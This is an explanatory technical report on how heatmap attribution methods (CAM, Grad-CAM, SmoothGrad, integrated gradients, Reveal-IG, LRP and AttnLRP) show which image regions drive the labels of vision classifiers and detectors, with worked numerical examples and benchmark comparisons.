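# How to show which parts and features of an object lead a vision model to recognise it

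## What has to be explained when a model recognises an object?

Object recognition means naming the things in an image. Since about 2012, the best systems have been deep neural networks, which process an image through many successive steps of arithmetic. Training on example images sets the weights, the adjustable numbers used in these steps. A trained network takes the pixels of a street photograph and outputs the label "cyclist" with a score. The output doesn't show whether the wheel, the helmet or the cycle lane may have led to that label. This hardly matters for sorting holiday pictures, but it matters for a car that brakes based on the label, because a network that recognises cyclists by the lane markings may miss one on a country road.

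Researchers in explainable AI have tried for more than a decade to recover the reasons behind a model's labels. Their best-known product is a copy of the image with the important regions coloured in. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) lists relevance maps, attribution maps, saliency maps, sensitivity maps and activation heatmaps as names for roughly the same thing. This report calls them all heatmaps, the plainest of these terms. What a heatmap can show depends on how the network gets from pixels to a label.

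### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network receives a colour image as a grid with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. It slides small filters across this grid. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights, nine for each colour. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and typically replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map, and its values are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The filters' patterns come from training, which tends to produce edge detectors in the early layers and filters for patterns that resemble whole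 objects in later layers (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

The last layers reduce the maps to one raw number per class, the class score (many papers call it the "logit"). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum over all classes. If a network with only two classes gives cyclist a score of 3.0 and pedestrian a score of 2.0, the probability of "cyclist" is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73. If we then cover something that had raised only the pedestrian score, and that score drops to 0, the probability of "cyclist" rises to 0.95 although the cyclist score has not changed. An explanation of the class score can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability for the same photograph.

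Instead of using sliding filters, a vision transformer cuts the image into squares and represents each one by a vector called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, each of which starts out as 768 raw numbers. The design, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adds a code for position to each token and puts one extra token in front that belongs to no square. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The weights sum to one and depend on how well the tokens match. After 12 to 32 such layers, depending on the size of the model, the network computes the class scores from the extra token alone.

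A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values, whereas self-attention can draw on the entire image from the first layer. By the time the model computes a class score, a token that started as a patch of wheel may contain information from anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid only loosely indicates what it represents.

### What a detector adds

A classifier gives one set of scores for the whole image, while an object detector gives a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) reports that images in the COCO collection contain seven labelled objects on average and as many as 63. A single photograph can therefore produce dozens of detections to explain. Each detection's class and box may also need separate explanations, because the features that led the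 model to choose the class "cyclist" may differ from those that determined the position of the box's left edge.

Detectors also produce more candidates than there are objects. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") network of 2016 divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. A separate step, non-maximum suppression, goes through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. Most convolutional detectors still depend on this step, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector that can run without it. DETR, the transformer-based detector of Carion and colleagues, also avoids the step. It makes a fixed number of predictions, well above the usual number of objects in an image, and labels the surplus "no object".

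The difference matters when explaining why a cyclist was missed. If there is a clean-up step, the network may have found the cyclist and the clean-up may then have deleted the box. A heatmap of the network's scores would not show this deletion.

### Why an outline of the object does not answer the question

Segmentation networks assign every pixel to a class, so they can outline a cyclist precisely. Some researchers have treated segmentation as a form of explanation, but Mohamed and colleagues object that it covers the whole object and doesn't show which parts of the image were relevant to the outcome.

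The evidence a model uses is often much smaller than the object. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues mapped the image regions behind individual class scores in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The maps highlighted the animal's head for "hen" and "briard", a breed of sheepdog, and the plates for "barbell". The region also changes with the class. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the upper, round part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the lower, flat part.

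Evidence can lie outside the object as well. A shortcut is a cue that occurs with the class in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as snow behind a wolf. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, deliberately built shortcuts into images. They placed items of clothing on unrelated background photographs and added a coloured square in the upper left corner, which matched the class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. At all three strengths, a standard convolutional network did better on test images that contained only the square than on images that contained only the garment. A pixel-accurate outline of the garment could therefore still leave out the network's main evidence. In another version, they gave the whole image a colour cast that matched the class, and such a cue has no outline.

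### Attribution, and a case where it works out exactly

An attribution gives each part of the input, or each feature inside the network, a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output. These numbers can be drawn over the image as a heatmap. A contribution is measured as a difference from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black, grey or blurred image.

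Suppose a network's cyclist score is a plain sum. On a grey baseline image, the score is 0.5. The photograph has three regions: a wheel, which adds 3.0, a rider, who adds 0.5, and a zebra crossing, which subtracts 1.0.

0.5 + 3.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 3.0

The attributions are unambiguous: 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0. They add up to 2.5, the gap between the baseline score and the final one. Greying out the wheel lowers the score by 3.0, whatever the state of the other two regions. The crossing lowers the label's score, but a heatmap that shows only positive amounts would leave it blank.

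Even here, someone has to choose the baseline. If it is a blurred image in which the wheel is still visible as a round smudge, its score might be 1.5. The wheel's contribution then shrinks to 2.0, although the network and the photograph haven't changed. The same choice affects tests of heatmaps, which often work by removing pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the replacement for the removed pixels among the settings to which such tests are sensitive.

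Some real networks have a last step of just this kind. Zhou and colleagues used networks that sum each of the final feature maps over all positions (strictly they average, which changes only the scale) and then take a weighted sum of the results as the class score. Write fₖ(p) for the value of feature map k at position p, and wₖ for the weight of that map for the chosen class. The score S is then

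S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p) = Σₚ M(p)

Since the order of addition makes no difference, the score splits exactly into one number M(p) for each position. The implied baseline is a set of all-zero feature maps. Two of the networks gave a 14 by 14 grid of these numbers. Rebuilding the networks in this form lowered classification accuracy by only one or two percentage points in most cases.

However, the positions are in the last feature maps, not in the photograph. Each value there depends on a wide area of the image, through all the filters and zeroing steps below it. Zhou and colleagues stretch the grid to the size of the image to get their heatmap. This is a reasonable way to picture the result, but it is exact only for positions in the feature maps, not for pixels.

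### When regions interact

The exact split requires each region to contribute independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and are careful not to endorse it. Their paper is about language models, but its definitions apply equally well to vision. The most common components of neural networks violate this assumption.

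The step that replaces negative results with zero can make it unclear how much each region contributes to the score. Suppose one unit in the network adds 1 for a wheel and 1 for a rider, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. Its output is 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. If an output of 1 raises the cyclist score by 3.5, the photograph still scores 0.5 + 3.5 − 1.0 = 3.0, but the wheel's share of the 3.5 is unclear. Removing the wheel lowers the score by 3.5, and so does removing the rider, so the two losses add up to 7.0, twice the amount to be divided. Yet adding only the wheel to the grey image changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders of adding the regions credits each with 1.75. These shares add up to 3.5, but they depend on a rule about fair division that comes from outside the network.

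Pooling has the opposite problem. If either of two wheels is enough to supply the largest value in a window, covering only one leaves the score unchanged. Removing regions one at a time therefore gives both wheels an attribution of zero, even though the model would no longer assign the label if both were covered. Self-attention makes these problems harder to avoid. Carion and colleagues chose it for DETR because it models every pairwise interaction, which helps the detector avoid duplicate boxes. Because the attention weights sum to one, increasing the weight on one region also reduces the total weight on the others.

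So there is usually no single correct heatmap. Two sound methods can produce different heatmaps for the same image because they divide up the joint effects differently.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

There is no correct answer to compare a heatmap against, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging it by whether it looks sensible. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and some input will always reveal where the two differ. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives a workable criterion, under which a heatmap should mark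 all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

A heatmap can have one of the two properties without the other. For the network that relied on the coloured square, a heatmap with its hot spot in an empty corner looks wrong but is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues then trained networks with an added penalty that pushes the attribution onto the garment. The share of attribution on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the garment raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the look of the heatmaps less. These are small artificial images, and naturally occurring shortcuts may behave differently. Still, a heatmap that highlights the object is weak evidence that the network uses the object, and even weaker if the network was trained to produce such heatmaps.

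### Four choices behind every explanation

A request to "explain this result" is incomplete until the person making it has settled four things. Three of them correspond to the scheme that *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses to sort interpretability methods.

One question is whether an explanation should identify a place in the image or a feature of the object. If a heatmap highlights a wheel, it doesn't show whether the model relied on the spokes, the round shape or the black rubber. *ConEx* (2026) criticises pixel heatmaps in general for this, arguing that they show where a model focuses but leave unclear which concepts drive its decision. A concept here is a feature inside the model that a person can name, such as "spoked wheel" or "haze". The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) describes the field as moving from "where" questions towards "what"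 questions, and concludes that no one technique suits every purpose.

Explanations can also differ in scope. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a doctor needs to know why a model reached its decision about one patient's X-ray. A zoologist may instead want to know which features a model uses to recognise a whole species of bird, and someone responsible for a high-reliability system may want all of the model's decision rules. Explanations at one level do not simply add up to explanations at another. For example, a hundred heatmaps centred on wheels do not show how the model handles a cyclist whose wheels are hidden behind a parked car.

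Then there is the question of contrast. "Why cyclist?" and "why cyclist rather than pedestrian?" sound alike, but they can have different answers even when every score is a plain sum. Here is the earlier example again, with invented contributions to a pedestrian score alongside:

| | Cyclist score | Pedestrian score | Cyclist minus pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
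| Wheel | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Rider | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Zebra crossing | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The rider raises the model's score for "cyclist" but raises the score for "pedestrian" more, so it is evidence for "cyclist" but against "cyclist rather than pedestrian". Counterfactual explanations extend this contrast by showing an altered image that the model would give the other label. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) treats them as a separate category, alongside attributions, concepts and written justifications.

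Finally, an explanation can come from a method applied to a trained model or from the model's own design. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts a set of concepts that people have named and then computes the class from those. Mohamed and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin favours building models this way because explanations added afterwards may leave out too much. Adding noise to the image also changes many of those explanations. However, *ConEx* points out that concept bottlenecks typically need extensive annotation of the training images. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as any other. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on how faithful they were. The attention weights of a vision transformer therefore need the same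 testing.

The choices constrain one another. Wan and colleagues note that someone who wants a heatmap for one image from an already trained classifier is left with two kinds of method, those that compute the attribution from the network's internal signals and those that change the image and measure the effect on the output.

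## How can a heatmap be computed from the network's internal signals?

A network computes millions of intermediate values as it turns a photograph into a class score, and anyone who has the model can read these values and compute gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A backward pass finds these rates for every pixel and every feature map at once, starting at the score and applying the chain rule layer by layer. Training uses the same pass, so deep learning libraries already include it, and a heatmap built on it can take little more computation than running the model once or twice.

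Researchers have turned these signals into many heatmaps, which often differ. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show widely varying maps from nine popular methods for one photograph of a bird. They assume that only one attribution can be faithful, and so infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful. That assumption is doubtful where regions interact, as with the wheel and the rider. Still, some of the differences come from faults with known causes.

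### Plain gradients

The simplest heatmap colours each pixel by its gradient:

M(x) = ∂S/∂x

S is the class score and x is the image. Each colour pixel has three gradients, and the map usually shows the largest absolute value among them. *xAI-CV* credits the idea to Simonyan and colleagues. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with black as 0. A pixel of brightness 200 and gradient 0.01 adds 2.0 to the score. A pixel of brightness 10 and gradient 0.05 adds only 0.5, yet the gradient map shows it five times as strongly. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives the correct contributions in this case, and this method is called "gradient × input". However, it can never highlight black pixels, because their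 value is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, where the heatmap cannot highlight the ball however much the network relies on it.

Both versions fail when the score saturates. For example, the score can already be so high that a slightly clearer wheel would not raise it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-pixel example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both versions give the pixel an attribution of zero, although it accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline.

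The other complaint about gradient maps is noise. They tend to look like scattered dots that only roughly follow the object. Smilkov and colleagues took one image and added so little noise that the result looked identical to a person. They then followed the gradient of a single pixel as the image changed gradually from one version to the other. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies:

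M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, and a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well. The map hardly changed beyond about 50 noisy copies, so the method takes around 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent, which is evidence that its maps are plausible. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, later measured how the highlighted pixels affect the network. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 photographs by attribution, then used that order both to restore pixels to a blurred image and to remove them from the original. With a good ranking, the score should rise quickly as pixels are restored and fall quickly as they are removed. For ResNet-50,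 a convolutional network, the gap between the two results was 0.165 for SmoothGrad and 0.021 for plain gradients when the ranking ignored signs. When the ranking used only positive attributions, SmoothGrad's gap shrank to 0.020. So SmoothGrad identifies pixels that matter, but its signs are a poor guide to which of them support the label.

Part of the reason may be that the sign of a gradient depends on context. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, the gradients for "ball" are negative when a dark ball is on a bright background, because brightening the ball would weaken the contrast, and positive when a white ball is on a dark background. SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that many of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and puts the resulting share of noise at up to 12.6 per cent.

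Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two other attempts at clearer maps, discard negative values during the backward pass. Their maps are crisp, but in *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical. To explain this, Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that both methods essentially recover the input image and do not reflect the network's decision, so sharpness is a bad reason to prefer a heatmap.

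### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline image x′ and the photograph x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The integral is the pixel's average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. If the baseline is black, the images along this line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. Multiplying the average gradient by the pixel's change in value from the baseline to the photograph gives the pixel's contribution.

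In the one-pixel example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

The attributions always add up in this way. Write g(α) for the score of the image at point α on the line. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's gradient times the speed at which that pixel is changing:

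g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

The method also assigns credit when regions interact. The earlier unit outputs 1 only when both a wheel and a rider are present, which adds 3.5 to the cyclist score. If both cues grow together from 0 to 1, the unit's output stays at zero until halfway and then has a gradient of 1 for each cue. The average gradient is 0.5 for each cue, so each gets 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. Averaging over the two orders of adding the regions, the principle behind Shapley values, gives the same result.

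Integrated gradients and averaging over orders do not always give the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be changed gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

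A different baseline can reverse the attribution in this example. If the first input already has the value 1 in the baseline, it doesn't change along the path and gets no credit, so the second input gets all of it. The score rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either baseline.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives zero attribution to any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline. A black baseline therefore leaves a cyclist's black tyres blank on the heatmap. Switching to a white baseline lets the tyres receive attribution but leaves a white jersey blank. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope can be altered slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that picture would partly describe the microscope.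 They chose black for their image networks, but noted that an image of random noise also meets both conditions and that black may simply give cleaner pictures of edges.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to get within 5 per cent. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in score, so if they do not, the number of steps is too small. With 50 steps, Murphy and Shrestha needed about 165 milliseconds per image for ResNet-50.

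Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Researchers have since derived the same method from several other sets of requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these proofs strengthen the case for the method but points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that a straight line from a black image is the right way to explain a photograph.

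### From a path of images to a path of distributions

One weakness of integrated gradients is its reliance on the images along that line. A photograph at 5 per cent of its brightness is unlike anything in the training data, but the network's response to it counts as much as its response near the real photograph. Murphy and Shrestha isolated the effect with simple functions of two inputs. They added a bump to the function's output far from the point they were explaining and moved the bump around. When it crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, the attribution changed substantially, although the function near the point had not changed. They call this a "shadow". On real photographs, integrated gradients assigned most of the attribution early in the path, while the images were still far from the input.

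Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path by a cloud of noisy images and follows the average score of the cloud. At the start, every colour value of every pixel comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in the normalised units that the network uses for its input. This is pure noise. Along the path, the means μᵢ move to the values in the photograph and the standard deviations σᵢ shrink to 0.25. The photograph gradually emerges from the noise, whereas in ordinary integrated gradients it emerges from darkness. With G for the average score and ℓᵢ for the logarithm of σᵢ², the attribution is

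aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt) dt

The first term is the change in the average score from moving the pixel's mean, and the second is the change from reducing its noise. The proof of completeness still applies because it requires only a path and a quantity that changes smoothly along it.

When pixels were ranked by positive attribution, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.104 for the next-best of the eight methods and 0.076 for ordinary integrated gradients. It also led by a wide margin on a vision transformer. When the ranking ignored signs, Reveal-IG scored 0.196 on ResNet-50, slightly below the 0.199 of a method that moves from a blurred image to a sharp one. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from separating evidence for the label from evidence against it.

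Murphy and Shrestha also removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the attributions predicted the change in score. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.02 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for Reveal-IG, the best of the eight methods. A correlation of 0.08 is very weak, so Reveal-IG's attributions are still a poor guide to how removing an arbitrary set of pixels changes the score.

Reveal-IG is also less exact, because its attributions add up to a change in the average score over noisy images, and that average may differ from the clean photograph's score. Reducing the final noise almost to zero would close that gap, but the result in the positive-evidence test then falls from 0.234 to 0.124, and the maps become less focused. The method takes roughly 1.1 seconds per image, about seven times as long as integrated gradients. The user still has to choose a starting point, and also a final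 noise level.

### Grad-CAM

Gradients can be measured at a network's internal layers as well as at the pixels. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the last convolutional feature maps, where filters respond to larger patterns but the grid of positions still exists. It extends the class activation maps (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues, which split the score exactly across positions but require a network whose last step is a weighted sum of feature maps. Grad-CAM works without rebuilding the network in that form. Selvaraju and colleagues report that rebuilding VGG-16, a well-known network, this way raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

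Each feature map fₖ first gets a weight, the average of the score's gradient over the map's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative results set to zero:

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p))

Suppose the last layer has two 2-by-2 maps. Map 1 responds to spokes and has the value 4 at the top left. Map 2 responds to walking legs and has the value 2 at the bottom right. The gradients of the cyclist score with respect to map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those with respect to map 2 are all −0.25.

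| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Dropping negative values keeps the spokes in the heatmap and removes the legs. Selvaraju and colleagues drop these values because they probably belong to other classes. They found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well. However, the step prevents a Grad-CAM heatmap from showing evidence against a label, such as the −0.5 needed to explain why a cyclist scored low.

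If the score is a weighted sum of the feature maps, the gradient for map k is wₖ at every position, so the average is also wₖ and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the negative values. In other networks, averaging can hide a position's effect on the score. If the four gradients for map 1 were 1.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, their average would be zero and the spokes would drop out of the heatmap, even though a stronger response at the top left would still raise the score. Deng and colleagues place Grad-CAM in the same family as integrated gradients, because both multiply a value by an averaged gradient. Integrated gradients average along a path, which preserves completeness, while Grad-CAM averages over positions and its values do not have to add up to a particular total.

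The grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. A wheel 40 pixels across spans two or three cells. As with CAM, software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces smooth blobs whose edges don't show where the evidence begins or ends.

Selvaraju and colleagues saw this limitation in a heatmap for a photograph of a cat, which located the animal but didn't show why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" rather than another kind. They therefore multiplied the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, and the result showed the cat's stripes. Given the later proof about guided backpropagation, the stripes may have come from the photograph rather than from the features the network used to classify it. Computing the heatmap from an earlier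 layer gives a finer grid, but they found that these maps distinguish less well between classes. Layer-CAM, which *xAI-CV* describes, combines maps from several depths to get some of the finer detail of earlier layers and some of the class discrimination of later ones.

Despite these faults, Grad-CAM became the standard method for convolutional networks, according to *xAI-CV*. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it gives clearly different maps for the two labels in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

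### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues took another route in 2015. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit hands its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. In the version known as the ε-rule, a unit j with inputs xᵢ and weights wⱼᵢ has the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, and input i receives

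Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)) Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a wheel adds 3 to a unit's sum and a zebra crossing subtracts 1, the sum is 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, the wheel receives 3 and the crossing receives −1.

If we ignore ε, the shares of each unit's relevance add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation rule). The contributions of the neurons in every layer sum to the class score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). In practice, the network's biases, which are constants added in each layer, absorb some of the total unless the method distributes that part among the inputs.

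Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap accurate, because a method that assigned the entire score to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point when it requires a faithful rule to approximate the original function as well as conserve relevance.

The ε-rule can produce a noisy heatmap when contributions nearly cancel. If the wheel adds 3 and the crossing subtracts 2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 30 and −29. These shares still add up to 1, but the pixels below receive large amounts of opposite sign, which appear as noise. The γ-rule reduces this by giving extra weight to positive connections. With γ = 0.25, the wheel counts as 3.75, the sum becomes 0.85, and the shares are about 4.4 and −3.4. The map is cleaner, but it favours evidence for the label.

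Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. They showed this with two small networks that compute the same function by different steps. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function from pixels to score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this property, called implementation invariance, among the common requirements, since attributions that lack it may reflect details of the architecture. The strength of the objection depends on what the heatmap is for. The two networks need the same heatmap if it should describe how the score depends on the pixels, but they may well need different ones if it should describe what happened inside the network.

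LRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass. Most of the effort goes into deriving a rule by hand for each kind of operation in the network.

### Why attention weights are not contributions

Vision transformers seem to come with a heatmap already inside. In each layer, every patch token has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The attention weights A measure how well each query matches each key, and the output O is a weighted mixture of the values:

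A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Here d is the length of the key vectors. A simple but not necessarily reliable heatmap shows how strongly the extra token, from which the network computes the class scores, attends to each patch.

But the weight is only one factor in the product AV. Suppose the extra token gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.8 and a patch of wheel a weight of 0.2. If the sky's value vector would add 0.1 to the cyclist score at full weight and the wheel's would add 2.0, their contributions are 0.08 and 0.40, so the wheel contributes five times as much despite its lower weight. The weights are also the same for every class, so they cannot show why the network chose "cyclist" over "pedestrian". Achtibat and colleagues add that attention leaves out the network's other components, such as the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

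Attention rollout is an attempt to follow the mixing through all the layers. As *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes it, the method averages the weights over the parallel attention units in each layer and adds the identity matrix I, because each token also carries its old content forward. It then combines the layers in order:

R_L = (A_L + I) R_(L−1), with R₀ = I

Rollout accounts for the exchange of information between tokens, but it produces the same map for every class, and Achtibat and colleagues found checkerboard patterns in the maps. Chefer and colleagues made rollout class-specific by weighting the attention with gradients. Their later version keeps only positive values, so, like Grad-CAM, it does not show evidence against a label.

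### Relevance propagation through attention

LRP can be applied to a whole transformer if it has rules for the operations that convolutional networks lack. An early version by Ali and colleagues used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, adds three rules.

In the product AV, the attention weights A and the values V both depend on the image, so AttnLRP splits the relevance of each term in the product equally between its attention weight and its value. This split conserves the total relevance.

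The softmax function, which turns the query–key matches into weights, is harder. If all its inputs are zero, it still produces equal weights of 1/N for N tokens, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs at all. AttnLRP lets that part absorb relevance. For an input xᵢ with output sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

With two inputs of 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost.

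Normalisation layers divide a token's numbers by a measure of their spread. Increasing all the inputs by 1 per cent therefore barely changes the output, so the sum of gradient × input over such a layer is almost exactly zero and the relevance is lost. Ali and colleagues avoided this by treating the divisor as a constant and passing the relevance straight through. Achtibat and colleagues keep that rule and derive it from a more general theory.

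They tested the methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each heatmap, they replaced the patches from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking. CP-LRP in the table is Ali and colleagues' method, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

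| Method | Area between the curves |
| --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

AttnLRP scores highest, but little of its advantage comes from its new treatment of attention. Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised the area from 2.53 to 6.06, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP added only 0.13. For this image model, suppressing noise in the ordinary linear layers mattered far more than sending relevance through the attention weights. The attention rules made more difference in language models. When LLaMa 2 predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93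 and CP-LRP 7.85. Achtibat and colleagues say that users still need to adjust γ for vision transformers, so the method is less automatic than a plain gradient.

### Newer architectures and HiLRP

Many current vision transformers depart from ViT's simple design. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested 14 existing attribution methods on ten architectures and found that each failed on at least one family. On EfficientViT, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the object less often than a randomly placed point did. Attention rollout is not defined for windowed attention.

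LRP can fail on these models without any visible sign. If the software has no rule for a normalisation layer, it falls back on ordinary gradients, and the total relevance drops to zero or, in other cases, grows to several times the score. The heatmap can still be brightest on the object, so it looks fine and passes a localisation test. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the attributions then no longer divide up the score, and their software stops the calculation if a normalisation layer's rule has not been applied.

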